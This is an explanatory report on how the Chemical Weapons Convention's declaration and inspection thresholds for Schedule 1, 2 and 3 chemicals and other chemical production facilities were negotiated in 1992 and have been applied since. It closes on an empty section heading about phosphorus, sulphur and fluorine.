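During the 1980s some delegations wanted the thresholds to match "militarily significant quantities" of agent. Von Wagner did not mention such a quantity when he explained the industry rules in his note. The treaty's closest equivalent is one tonne, which is both the limit on a country's total holding of Schedule 1 chemicals and the capacity at which a plant counts as a weapons factory. This suggests that negotiators thought less than a tonne of agent a year was too little to matter much in war. But the capacity limit was still "one-two" tonnes in January 1992, much as it had been in 1989, and negotiators may have chosen the lower number out of caution or convenience.

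The thresholds for industry are not consistently based on a military quantity. If they were, the threshold for the nerve agent precursors in Schedule 3 would be much lower than the one for phosgene, as the three experts had proposed in 1987, but both are 30 tonnes.

Von Wagner described the purpose of routine inspections as "steady and continuous confidence building", with challenge inspections as the safety net for concrete suspicions. On that view, a threshold has to cover enough of the industry for governments to trust one another's declarations, even if it misses the smallest plant that could supply an army. The argument's weakness is that it relies on challenge inspections, and no government had requested one by mid-2025.

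The Schedule 2 thresholds were "agreed figures", according to the note, which gives no calculation for them. All are powers of ten, and they rise as the risk falls, from the most worrying toxic chemical to the precursors. This looks like a ranking by orders of magnitude, which is reasonable when nobody can defend an exact number.

By 1992 most delegations wanted BZ in Schedule 2 instead of Schedule 1, so that civilian firms could use it without a national ceiling. Its asterisk, which marks much lower thresholds, reflected what von Wagner, the chairman, called its particular risk. This is the only case in which he gave such a reason for a low threshold. The 1-kilogram figure therefore has a technical reason, but it also compensated for moving BZ to a more lenient schedule.

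The Conference on Disarmament's explanatory note shows that the Schedule 3 rules were a bargain. Von Wagner acknowledged that the inspection threshold was "closer to the high end of figures under discussion", and that a number of delegations had consistently questioned several parts of his text, including the decision to cover only producers. That decision probably excluded more sites from the treaty's coverage than any likely change in the tonnage would have, since von Wagner called the consumers of these chemicals a "wide area". Other delegations disliked the limits on inspectors' access and the fact that governments could not nominate sites for inspection.

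Delegations also traded concessions on tonnages for concessions on which chemicals to list. One proposal would have removed six chemicals from Schedule 3. Two were precursors of nitrogen mustards, a family of blister agents, and some negotiators thought these dangerous enough for Schedule 2. In the compromise, the two precursors stayed in Schedule 3 and three other chemicals came off the lists. Von Wagner asked delegations to judge this result together with the exemption for consumers, which reduced the number of firms that would have to report and so could reassure governments that thought the list too long.

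### Plants that made nothing on the lists

Von Wagner's hardest question was whether the treaty should cover factories that made no scheduled chemicals. A modern multipurpose plant can switch products, so a list of chemicals will always miss some of the places where a government could make weapons. But there are a great many such plants, and almost none have any connection with weapons. He summarised the delegations' positions by their slogans. Some wanted a "deep and narrow" system, with thorough checks on few plants, others wanted a "broad and shallow" one, with light checks on many, and a third group wanted "nothing beyond Schedule 3 facilities".

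Von Wagner did not name the countries in each camp, but the working papers listed in the committee's final report give some indication. West Germany and the United Kingdom had proposed ideas for such plants in the late 1980s. On 13 May 1992 ten governments submitted a joint paper on "other relevant facilities": Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three weeks later twelve other countries responded to the chairman's May working paper with their own texts, including one on all of Article VI, which covers permitted activities. They were Algeria, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Mexico, Myanmar, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Zaire.

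The twelve appear to have wanted the lighter system. Von Wagner wrote that his Schedule 3 rules, with a high inspection threshold and narrow access, reflected the essence of the twelve's paper. He also listed those rules among the concessions that balanced the wide coverage of other plants. But developing countries did not simply oppose the inspections that Western governments favoured. Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya and Pakistan had earlier joined three other countries in a paper suggesting how short-notice inspections of both Schedule 3 and "other relevant" facilities might work.

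Export controls gave some countries a reason to accept more inspection than they wanted. Some delegations argued that treaty members should drop their restrictions on chemical trade with one another once the treaty was in force. Others defended each government's right to control its exports. Von Wagner argued that inspection and trade should develop together, because inspections would create the confidence that made trade restrictions less necessary. If the treaty did not cover most of the chemical industry, it would create less of that confidence. The members of the Australia Group coordinate their controls on chemical exports. In early August Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, promised the Conference on the group's behalf that they would review those controls in light of how the treaty was carried out.

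Von Wagner thought that further debate would not show how inspections of these plants would work in practice. He also refused to accept the "lowest common denominator", which would have left the plants out. His solution was to list them immediately and postpone most of the argument about inspecting them.

The list would be broad but require only basic details of each site. Within 30 days of joining, a government would name every site above the threshold of 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for PSF chemicals. It could ask the Technical Secretariat for help in compiling the list. Von Wagner called 200 tonnes a "high" threshold and presented it as a concession to those who opposed wide coverage.

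The lower threshold for PSF chemicals has a clearer technical basis, at least in the choice of elements. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, often with fluorine or sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur, so a plant that already works with these elements is more likely to have suitable equipment and experience. The 30-tonne figure is harder to explain, but negotiators may have borrowed it from Schedule 3, which has the same declaration threshold.

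Under the draft, inspections of OCPFs would start at the beginning of the fourth year after the treaty's entry into force, unless the member states decided otherwise at their regular meeting in the third year. The Technical Secretariat would choose sites at random, weighted by geographical spread and by what it knew about each site. Proposals from governments would also count, but the member states would decide how at the same third-year meeting. Inspectors would concentrate on the plants making the chemicals in question, especially PSF plants, and the host government could restrict what they saw there.

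Governments that wanted these plants covered therefore had them listed from the first month. Those that resisted got three years without inspections and another chance to argue their case. The delay also suited the inspectors, who would be busy during those years with initial visits to Schedule 2 sites. The member states were to review the whole system for industry at their first special session, in light of experience.

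The twelve countries sent preliminary comments on 26 June 1992, and on 24 July they proposed amendments jointly with Cuba and Ethiopia. Russia, Cuba and Peru submitted their own amendments three days later. None of this changed a declaration or inspection threshold. On 3 September the Conference, which had 39 members after German unification, agreed on the treaty, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Agreement to Ban Protection, Use & Stockpiling of Chemical Weapons Is Reached* (1992). Governments began signing it in Paris on 13 January 1993.

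## The 1993 limits for Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals

The treaty signed in Paris sets maximum quantities for Schedule 1 chemicals. Its quantities for Schedule 2 chemicals only determine when a government must declare a site and when inspectors may routinely visit it.

### One tonne, 10 kilograms and 100 grams

The one-tonne limit covers all of a country's Schedule 1 chemicals together. Under Part VI of the Verification Annex, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, it applies both to what a country holds at any time and to what it acquires in a year by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks.

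The OPCW (2020) told governments to apply the existing rules in Part VI to the four entries added to Schedule 1 in 2020. The quantities did not change, so more chemicals now count towards the same one-tonne limit.

The annex also sets limits of 10 kilograms and 100 grams a year, below the national ceiling of one tonne. Only one facility besides the single small-scale facility may do protective work, such as testing detectors, but the annex does not limit the number of research, medical or pharmaceutical facilities. A hundred of these producing 10 kilograms each in a year would reach the national ceiling.

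Laboratories that are exempt because they synthesise less than 100 grams a year still count towards the country's one-tonne limit, although nobody reports their chemicals to the OPCW. The wording omits laboratories that make exactly 100 grams, because one paragraph covers facilities making "more than 100 g" and the next covers laboratories making "less than 100g". The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) closes this gap by asking governments to approve any laboratory that expects to make 100 grams or more. The exemption does not cover protective work, so a facility that makes even a few milligrams for this purpose needs approval and a declaration. This rule is probably stricter because research on defence against a nerve agent can closely resemble research on using one.

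### Vessel limits at the single small-scale facility

The annex kept the vessel limits from the 1992 drafts for the single small-scale facility. Each reaction vessel could hold up to 100 litres, and all vessels larger than 5 litres could together hold up to 500 litres. A facility could therefore have five vessels of the maximum size, or more smaller ones.

The annex also bans production lines set up for continuous operation. In batch production, workers must empty the vessel after each reaction before starting the next. A continuous line takes in ingredients and delivers product without stopping, so even a small vessel can have a large yearly output. This matters for the small flow reactors that industry adopted later. Without the ban, the limits on volume would do little to restrict how much a facility could make.

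Even with the ban, the vessel limits do not guarantee that output stays below a tonne, since a facility can run one batch after another, but they make a large excess slower to produce and harder to hide. Inspectors measure the equipment against these limits on their first visit and check the declared quantities on later ones, with the help of monitoring instruments kept on site.

The single small-scale facility also needs a legal exemption, because its capacity may exceed the 1 tonne a year at which a plant counts as a weapons production facility. The Convention's definition of a weapons production facility, which NACWC reproduces, excludes it by name. Without this exemption, a government would have to close a facility that could make a tonne or more a year, even if it made only a few kilograms.

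A government must send the Technical Secretariat a description of a new facility, including an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams, at least 180 days before the facility starts operating. It must give the same notice of planned changes. Every year, the government reports how much of each chemical the facility made, used and stored, along with the production methods and any listed precursors used, and it forecasts the next year's production.

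According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by UKNA, the British national authority for the treaty, the OPCW gives at least 24 hours' notice before its inspection team lands in the country, and a Schedule 1 inspection has no time limit. The OPCW has inspected each British Schedule 1 site every two to three years on average.

The rules for transferring Schedule 1 chemicals between countries apply to any quantity. A country may send them only to another State Party, which may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the Technical Secretariat at least 30 days before the transfer. States Parties have relaxed this notice period once, for saxitoxin, the toxin that causes paralytic shellfish poisoning. For medical or diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less, the governments may give notice as late as the time of transfer.

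### The three Schedule 2 thresholds

The Schedule 2 declaration thresholds are 1 kilogram a year for BZ, 100 kilograms for the other two chemicals in Part A and 1 tonne for the precursors in Part B. The two 100-kilogram chemicals are amiton and PFIB (US Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). Amiton is a nerve agent that began as a pesticide, and PFIB is a poisonous gas that can form when factories make fluorinated plastics.

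Routine inspection starts at ten times these figures, so the OPCW knows about the sites in between only from what their governments report. A plant could make 900 kilograms of amiton a year without being subject to routine inspection, although that is almost as much as a country may hold of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined.

This matters less in practice because there is little commerce in Part A chemicals. The OPCW handbook notes that nobody trades them internationally in declarable quantities. It puts world trade in all Schedule 2 chemicals at about 5,000 tonnes a year, compared with 300,000 tonnes for Schedule 3. Most firms that deal with the Schedule 2 rules therefore probably handle Part B precursors.

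The thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical that a plant actually makes, processes or consumes, or expects to, rather than the amount it could make. A versatile plant that could make hundreds of tonnes of a precursor in a year stays undeclared if it makes 900 kilograms. The declaration includes capacity only if the plant has passed the threshold based on those actual or expected amounts. The government then calculates capacity as if the plant made only that chemical all year. The definition of a weapons production facility uses capacity instead, which is the better measure of what a plant could do in a crisis. However, a threshold based on capacity would have covered many multipurpose plants that rarely or never handle a Schedule 2 chemical.

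### Which activities count

Processing and consumption count for Schedule 2, so the rules apply to customers as well as manufacturers. Diluting a chemical counts as processing. In May 1997 the Conference of the States Parties, the OPCW's full assembly of members, decided that burning a chemical in a waste treatment unit counts as consumption. In a separate decision that month, it decided that repackaging counts as neither processing nor consumption. A site that only imports or exports a Schedule 2 chemical does not have to be declared, but its trade counts in the national totals.

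Only the weight of the chemical itself counts. In an OPCW example, a plant that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution of a Part B chemical reports 7.80 tonnes. Separate rules cover mixtures too dilute to count.

The annex set no minimum for national totals, so a government that read it literally had to report even a few grams that a university imported for research. In 2002 the Conference decided to apply the same three figures to these totals, so that governments need report an activity only if it exceeds 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne across the whole country.

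### Three years back and one year ahead

A Schedule 2 plant that passes the threshold once remains subject to declaration for three years. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a plant that made more than a kilogram of BZ in 1995 and none in the next two years. The company still had to declare "0" production for 1997. This rule keeps a site under observation when production is irregular, as it often is in plants that make one product for a few weeks and then switch to another.

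Governments do not always follow this rule. According to the OPCW handbook, several stop sending declarations for a site once its activity falls below the threshold. The Technical Secretariat cannot tell whether the site has fallen below the threshold or the government has forgotten to declare it. Some sites are also discovered only after several years of operation, and the handbook asks governments to submit declarations for the missing years as far as the records allow.

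On joining the treaty, a government must also declare every site that made a Schedule 2 chemical for chemical weapons at any time since 1 January 1946, regardless of the quantity.

The forecast for the coming year is due at least 60 days before the year begins. It gives the expected quantities and the periods of activity, accurate to within three months. If a company later plans to start work with another Schedule 2 chemical or to exceed its forecast, the government must declare the change at least five days before the activity starts. Many of these updates arrive late, and the Secretariat learns of some only from the following year's declaration or during an inspection.

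The need for updates gives companies a reason to overestimate. A footnote to a 1997 decision on changes to declarations predicted that sites would add a margin to their forecasts. An estimate of 11 tonnes can make a site inspectable even if the site uses only 9.

### An invented site

For example, a company might operate a site with three plants, each in its own building. Plant A blends thiodiglycol into ink, and plant B turns it into a polymer. Plant C blends small amounts of thiodiglycol and of dimethyl methylphosphonate. Both chemicals are in Part B of Schedule 2, and each has a declaration threshold of 1 tonne and an inspection threshold of 10 tonnes.

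| Year | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C | Status of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 t thiodiglycol | 0.7 t thiodiglycol | 0.6 t thiodiglycol and 0.9 t dimethyl methylphosphonate | Not declarable |
| 2 | 1.4 t | 0.7 t | Same | Declarable |
| 3 | 8 t | 7 t | Same | Declarable, not inspectable |
| 4 | 12 t | 7 t | Same | Declarable and inspectable |
| 5 to 7 | None | None | None | Declarable and inspectable |
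| 8 | None | None | None | Not declarable |

In year 1 the site handles 2.1 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but no single plant handles more than a tonne. Plant C handles 1.5 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals in total, but each chemical is counted separately and none exceeds its threshold. The site does not have to be declared for its activity in year 1.

In year 2 plant A exceeds one tonne, and a single plant above that threshold makes the whole site declarable. If the company plans the increase in time, the government must declare it by early November of year 1. Under the US rules, the company leaves out plants that are individually below the threshold, so it reports only the 1.4 tonnes from plant A.

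In year 3, plants A and B are both above the declaration threshold, so the site reports their combined 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol. But neither plant exceeds 10 tonnes by itself, so the site is not open to routine inspection. The form for quantities shows only site totals, so the Secretariat could easily mistake the site for an inspectable one. The OPCW handbook therefore asks governments to point out such cases in a covering letter or a comment.

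The outcome also depends on what counts as one plant. Part I of the annex defines a plant as a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building", which leaves room for judgement when two production lines share storage or a control room. If plants A and B counted as one, the site would be inspectable in year 3.

In year 4 plant A exceeds 10 tonnes, which makes the site inspectable that year, or slightly earlier if the company's forecast was accurate. All work with these chemicals then stops, but the 12 tonnes still count in the three-year look-back until the end of year 7.

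### What a Schedule 2 inspection involves

Under Part VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a site above the inspection threshold should receive its first inspection within a year after its activity is first declared. During this visit, the team also drafts a facility agreement, unless the government and the Secretariat agree that the site does not need one. The agreement specifies how frequent and thorough later inspections should be.

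The 96-hour limit on an inspection starts when the team reaches the site and excludes the briefings before and after the work. In Britain a team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it takes samples, according to the UKNA guide. They arrive knowing little about the manufacturing process, so company staff begin with a briefing of up to three hours on the site's layout, products and safety rules. After an optional tour, the inspectors propose a plan, walk through the plant and compare its records with the government's declaration. They could insist on working through the night but normally keep to the site's working hours.

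The inspectors concentrate on the declared plant. They may follow the chemical from the delivery area through the pipes to the reaction vessels, which they view from the outside, and on to storage and waste treatment. If they ask to see other parts of the site, the facility agreement governs their access. Where no agreement exists, the company can use "managed access", which lets it protect sensitive equipment and papers.

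Sampling can reveal an undeclared scheduled chemical, but inspectors depend on records of deliveries, production and sales to establish how many tonnes a plant used in an earlier month. In a four-day visit, they can confirm that the equipment suits the declared work and that the records are consistent. The visit is weaker evidence about earlier production if the company falsifies its records, although the false records would also have to match the stocks on site and perhaps a trading partner's figures.

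The limit of two inspections a year covers only Schedule 2 inspections. A site that also has plants under other parts of the annex can receive more routine inspections because, under a 1997 decision, inspections under each part are counted separately. Even at a plant that makes both Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, inspectors must follow the rules of the part under which they are inspecting.

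### How risk sets the timing of later visits

During the first inspection, the team assesses the risk that the site poses to the treaty. The annex lists five factors: how toxic the listed chemicals and the products made from them are, how much of these chemicals the site usually stores, how much of their raw materials it usually stores, how much the plants can produce, and how easily the site could convert to making toxic chemicals and filling them into weapons. The Secretariat must consider this risk and the results of earlier visits when it decides how often to return, and it must keep the exact date unpredictable.

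These factors partly make up for what the thresholds miss. A plant's yearly tonnage does not measure its spare capacity or how quickly it could switch to another product, but the Secretariat can consider both once the site is inspectable. The assessment does not help with a highly adaptable plant that stays below 10 tonnes, because inspectors never make a first visit.

British Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three to four years on average, according to UKNA, so the limit of two inspections a year makes little difference to them.

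### What counts as production

The Convention defines production as the formation of a chemical through a reaction. After the treaty entered into force, States Parties still had to settle how this definition applied in several cases.

Some Schedule 1 chemicals are toxins extracted from plants or animals rather than made by chemical reaction. In May 1997 the Conference decided that extracting and isolating such a toxin in amounts above the declaration threshold requires a declared Schedule 1 facility. In December it added that reactions carried out by living organisms or enzymes also count as production. Castor oil mills then posed a problem because castor beans contain ricin. After advice from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and a meeting of experts, the Conference exempted the mills in 2000. The OPCW handbook explains that the process destroys the ricin without isolating it.

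Some plants recover a Schedule 2 chemical after using it and feed it back into the process, so the same few hundred kilograms may go round many times a year. If every cycle counted, a small stock could appear as many tonnes of consumption. Under another decision of May 1997, a plant that recycles a chemical in a continuous process must be declared if the amount inside the equipment plus the amount added during the year to replace losses exceeds the declaration threshold. A plant with 600 kilograms of a Part B chemical in circulation and 300 kilograms of yearly top-ups has a total of 900 kilograms, which is below the threshold. The handbook describes recycling plants above the threshold as very rare.

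The longest dispute was about captive use, in which a plant makes a chemical in one step of a process and uses it up in a later step. The chemical never reaches a storage tank, and the company may never weigh it. A government could reasonably argue that such a chemical is only a stage in making something else. The opposing argument was that an operator who can make several tonnes of a nerve agent precursor inside closed pipes might be able to alter the equipment and draw it off. While governments disagreed, identical plants could have different obligations in different countries, which the Conference called an "uneven application of the Convention".

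In 2003 the Conference decided that production of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical covers every step within the same plant, including purification. The decision addressed plants that first formed a chemical in a mixture too weak to report and then concentrated it. Purification in a separate plant counts as processing.

The 2003 decision also excluded "transient intermediates", which exist so briefly that nobody could isolate them even by stopping the process or dismantling the plant. In November 2004 the Conference decided that a more stable chemical, made and used up within one manufacturing sequence, counts as produced if it lasts long enough to be isolated, even if the plant does not isolate it in normal operation. This test fits the treaty's concern with diversion better than one based on whether the operator actually removes the chemical. Companies often do not measure these chemicals,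 so they may calculate the quantities from the theory of the process. Governments had until 1 January 2005 to apply the decision to Schedule 2 and until 1 January 2006 for Schedule 3.

In 2005 the Conference extended the same rule to Schedule 1, where it has more serious consequences. A Schedule 2 plant that has to count an intermediate only has to report it and perhaps accept an inspection. But a drug manufacturer whose process briefly formed more than 10 kilograms of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year would break a production limit, even if none of it left the equipment. The Scientific Advisory Board knew of no such process at the time, but the Conference acknowledged that the limits might one day hinder legitimate medical or pharmaceutical work. If a government asks to change a limit for a particular chemical in captive use, the Executive Council must act by its second regular session after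 receiving the request.

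## The 1993 limits for Schedule 3 commodity chemicals

Schedule 3 chemicals have much higher thresholds than Schedule 2 chemicals because industry uses them as ordinary raw materials. A plant can make up to 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year before its government has to declare the site.

### Why industry makes them in bulk

Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are small, reactive molecules that manufacturers use to build larger ones. Hydrogen cyanide goes into ingredients for nylon and acrylic plastics, according to the market analysts IHS Markit (2020). Manufacturers also use it to make the sodium cyanide that mines use to extract gold. The market research firm GII Research estimates the world market for hydrogen cyanide at 941,500 tonnes in 2022, more than 30,000 times the declaration threshold. This estimate is rough, and it may be too low if it omits what companies make for their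 own use.

In 2021, 27 per cent of the world's phosgene was used to make an ingredient of flexible polyurethane foam and 13 per cent to make polycarbonate (IHS Markit, 2021). China accounts for about 40 per cent of demand. Covestro, Yantai Wanhua and BASF own 64 per cent of the world's phosgene production capacity (Chemical Weekly, 2024).

Companies consider phosgene too dangerous to ship in bulk, so they use it in the plant that makes it. Hydrogen cyanide is also hard to transport, and IHS Markit found no international trade in it. The firm that makes either chemical is usually the one that uses it, so a rule about producers also covers most users.

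Other Schedule 3 chemicals are widely traded, including phosphorus oxychloride, a nerve agent precursor, and triethanolamine, a lotion ingredient that is also a precursor of a nitrogen mustard. Governments reported about 569,311 tonnes of international trade in Schedule 3 chemicals for 2023, according to OPCW (2025). That was about 60 times the trade in Schedule 2 chemicals and almost twice the yearly figure in the OPCW's handbook.

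### Thirty tonnes at a plant, 200 at a site

Part VIII of the annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, applies the 30-tonne threshold to each chemical at each plant separately, so two plants that each make 20 tonnes of phosgene do not make their site declarable.

The inspection threshold applies to the whole site. Inspectors may visit declared sites that make more than "200 tonnes aggregate of any Schedule 3 chemical above the declaration threshold". A site that makes 190 tonnes of phosgene and 25 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide stays below the inspection threshold, because the 25 tonnes are below the declaration threshold and do not count. If it made 120 tonnes of one and 90 tonnes of the other, the total would be 210 tonnes. "Aggregate" suggests adding the two amounts, which would make the site inspectable, but a government could read "any Schedule 3 chemical" as meaning each chemical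 separately.

Only production counts for Schedule 3, so the 2004 decision on captive use matters a great deal. Phosgene, for example, often goes straight from one process step to the next. The OPCW declaration form now has separate codes for chemicals that the site uses as soon as they form, stores for later use, or sends to another factory or a trader.

### Reporting in bands

Governments report a site's output of each Schedule 3 chemical in bands divided at 200, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tonnes. Other governments can ask the Technical Secretariat for the site's name, address and declared chemicals, but Part VIII does not entitle them to the production band.

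Bands reduce paperwork because, unlike a Schedule 2 site, a Schedule 3 site has to report an increase over its forecast only if the increase moves it into a higher band or across a threshold. For example, output could rise from 11,000 to 90,000 tonnes without an update.

The drawback is that the Secretariat learns little about quantities. If a site makes two chemicals in the lowest band, its total could be from 60 to 400 tonnes, so the bands alone do not show whether it has passed 200 tonnes. National production totals are more exact, but governments round them to three significant figures. A country that made 941,500 tonnes would report 942,000, which is 500 tonnes too high.

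### A shorter inspection, and no guaranteed first visit

The table compares routine inspections under the two schedules. Its information on differences in access comes from Part VIII and from *Chemical Industry Inspections*, the National Authority CWC's manual for the Indian officials who escort inspectors.

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours |
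| Maximum length, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| First inspection | Within a year of the first declaration | No deadline; random selection |
| Facility agreement | Normal | Only if the inspected country asks for one |
| Access to records | As the aims of the inspection require | Only if both sides agree that it would help |
| Access beyond the declared plants | Under the facility agreement or managed access | As far as both sides agree |
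| Check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical | Yes | No |

Inspectors may look at the same parts of a plant under both schedules, but they have a quarter of the time at a Schedule 3 site. Companies also get longer notice of a Schedule 3 inspection, which helps them gather staff and papers but gives any dishonest company more time to prepare.

Inspectors may take samples at a Schedule 3 site, but an outside laboratory becomes involved only if a question remains unresolved. Sampling is rare. Inspectors took samples in six of the 200 industry inspections they carried out across all categories in 2024.

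The lack of a compulsory first inspection probably matters more than the shorter time on site. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites above the inspection threshold, compared with 42 of 229 Schedule 2 sites. At that rate, an average Schedule 3 site would be inspected once every 37 years. Britain received eight Schedule 3 inspections between 1997 and 2025, the last in 2012, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). It received 48 Schedule 2 inspections over the same period.

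National officials sometimes visit a site even when international inspectors do not. UKNA makes a preliminary visit to British Schedule 3 sites that have passed 200 tonnes, to explain the company's legal duties and what an inspection would involve.

### Do the high thresholds make sense?

The best argument for high thresholds is that weighing cannot reveal a small diversion from a very large plant. One tonne is 0.001 per cent of the output of a plant that makes 100,000 tonnes a year, which is probably less than the error in the plant's own measurements. More exact declarations would not solve this problem. Inspectors are more likely to notice equipment that does not fit the declared work, or traces of a Schedule 1 chemical, than a missing tonne.

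This argument is weaker for small plants. At a plant that makes 25 tonnes a year, a missing tonne would be 4 per cent of output and might well show up in the accounts. But that plant is below the declaration threshold, so the OPCW does not know that it exists. Its yearly output would be 25 times the total amount of Schedule 1 chemicals that a country may hold. The comparison is imperfect because phosgene is much less poisonous than a nerve agent, but Schedule 3 also includes nerve agent precursors.

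The inspection threshold exempts few Schedule 3 sites. Of the 400 that governments had declared by the end of 2024, only 26 were below it, whereas about half of the declared Schedule 2 sites were below the Schedule 2 threshold. The burden on Schedule 3 companies is light mainly because the rules don't cover users of the chemicals and because the OPCW selects few sites for inspection, under a yearly cap that covers both Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs.

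A factory that buys 500 tonnes of phosphorus oxychloride a year, for example, does not have to be declared for it, and neither does the trader who supplies it. Some of these factories are declared to the OPCW anyway as OCPFs, but that declaration does not have to name their raw materials. Declaring every user would give inspectors more information, but it would also create paperwork for a great many firms with no connection to weapons.

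Much activity with scheduled chemicals can remain below the thresholds, as it does in Britain. The number of organisations declaring Schedule 3 production there fell from 14 in 1998 to none in 2025. The number declaring unscheduled organic chemicals also fell by more than half, so a likely cause is that British chemical manufacturing shrank. Yet in 2025, 253 organisations reported trade or smaller-scale activities with Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to the British government. The government sets no minimum quantity for these reports, and the OPCW receives the information only as national totals.

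### What import and export reports add

Trade reports cover many countries that have no Schedule 3 producers. In 2023, 124 States Parties traded Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 35 had declarable Schedule 3 sites. A country that imports all its phosphorus oxychloride has no plant to declare, but its purchases should appear in its own import figures and in its suppliers' export figures.

Exporting countries' figures could reveal imports that a government hid, though the reports do not name the buyers. The Secretariat has no such check for production.

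Under the 2002 decision on minimum quantities for national totals, a government reports its imports or exports of a Schedule 3 chemical only if the total for the year exceeds 30 tonnes. It then lists every partner country, but writes "<30 tonnes" for any that traded less than that. States Parties have not agreed on a similar minimum for national production totals.

For exports to countries outside the treaty, the exporting government must obtain a certificate in which the importing government names the end users, describes how they will use the chemical and promises not to pass it on. Exports to States Parties need no certificate, even for much larger quantities. Consumer goods packaged for retail sale and products that contain 30 per cent or less of the chemical are also exempt. Seven States Parties reported exports to three countries outside the treaty for 2023. The exporting country keeps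 the certificates, so the Secretariat does not normally see them.

### Why the two sides' figures disagree

States Parties reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between them for 2023. Each transfer is the yearly total for one chemical traded between two countries, not a single shipment. Of the 807 transfers above the declaration thresholds, 567 (70 per cent) did not match. The mismatches involved 89 States Parties.

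Some governments lack the laws to collect the data, and some traders and customs officers do not know about the reporting requirement. Countries have also used different concentration limits for mixtures, so one country may count a shipment that its trading partner leaves out.

Other mismatches come from simple mistakes. In an example from the OPCW handbook, an importer records 40 tonnes of diethyl phosphite as dimethyl phosphite. Two chemicals can share a customs code, or have registry numbers that are easy to mistype. Some countries use a comma to mark thousands and others use it as a decimal point, which can turn 60 tonnes into 60,000.

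Timing and trade routes cause further problems. If 60 tonnes leave port in December 2019 and arrive in January 2020, the exporter reports them for one year and the importer for the next. An importer may name the country that made the chemical or sent the invoice instead of the country that shipped it. A trader may also move a chemical through a free port without clearing customs, so the seller and the final buyer both name a country that reported nothing.

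One mistake can produce two mismatches, so the 567 mismatches probably come from fewer than 567 errors. When the importer records the wrong phosphite, the chemical shipped and the chemical recorded each appear to have been traded by only one side. The late-December shipment produces a mismatch in both years.

In 2008 the Conference adopted voluntary guidelines to make the reports more consistent. They define imports and exports by the physical movement of the chemical, exclude countries it only passes through, and recommend that importers name the country that dispatched it. The 2023 mismatch rate shows that voluntary definitions have not solved the problem, and they cannot prevent clerical errors or make up for missing laws.

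Because a mismatch has so many innocent explanations, it is weak evidence of diversion, and a real diversion could be hard to tell from bad bookkeeping. Matching figures are more informative because two governments have reported the same trade, but they still do not show what the buyer did with the chemical.

The Secretariat writes to both governments when their figures for a chemical differ by more than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. The governments then check their records, question the companies and compare data. Some national laws forbid officials from sharing a company's trade figures with another government. Officials there may only be able to give the approximate arrival date or the port of entry, or ask the company to contact its trading partner directly.

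## The 1993 limits for plants that make no listed chemical

The OPCW learns about plants that make chemicals outside the Schedules from a yearly list of other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). Governments send it no trade figures or national totals for these chemicals. OCPFs are the treaty's broadest category, and inspectable sites range from those making one product in one reaction vessel to those with more than a hundred multipurpose plants. Robert Mathews, a scientific adviser to the Australian delegation in Geneva from 1985 to 1992, explained the thinking behind the category in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2009).

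### Two tests for the list

Part IX of the Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government to list every plant site that meets either of two tests. A site meets the first if it "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (DOCs) in the previous calendar year. It meets the second if at least one of its plants synthesised "more than 30 tonnes of an unscheduled discrete organic chemical" containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The annex calls such plants PSF plants.

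Every site that meets the first test is open to routine inspection. A site listed under the second test is open to it only if one of its PSF plants "produced during the previous calendar year more than 200 tonnes of a PSF-chemical". Read literally, this rule opens no additional sites to inspection, because PSF chemicals are unscheduled DOCs and a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of one already meets the first test.

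The list leaves out sites that "exclusively produced explosives or hydrocarbons". Hydrocarbons, such as ethylene and benzene, contain only carbon and hydrogen. Some negotiators had pressed for exemptions because they thought certain plants less relevant to weapons and wanted a list of manageable length. According to Mathews, the exemption for explosives had more to do with keeping certain military facilities off the list. Because of the word "exclusively", a petrochemical works that also makes other organic chemicals can lose the exemption.

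The table applies these rules to some invented sites.

| Site and its output last year | On this year's list? | Open to routine inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent works: 60,000 t of acetone | Yes | Yes |
| Pesticide plant: 90 t of one phosphorus compound | Yes | No |
| Contract manufacturer: six fluorine compounds, 25 t of each | No | No |
| The same manufacturer with nine such compounds | Yes, because the site total is 225 t | Yes |
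| Petrochemical works: 500,000 t of ethylene and benzene only | No | No |
| Dye works that opened this January | No | No |

The dye works is missing because the list covers the previous year and includes no forecast. Governments have 90 days from the start of each year to update it, so a plant that opened in January 2026 need not appear until the end of March 2027. A site that stood idle for a whole year drops off the list, even if all its equipment is still in place.

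### Why phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine

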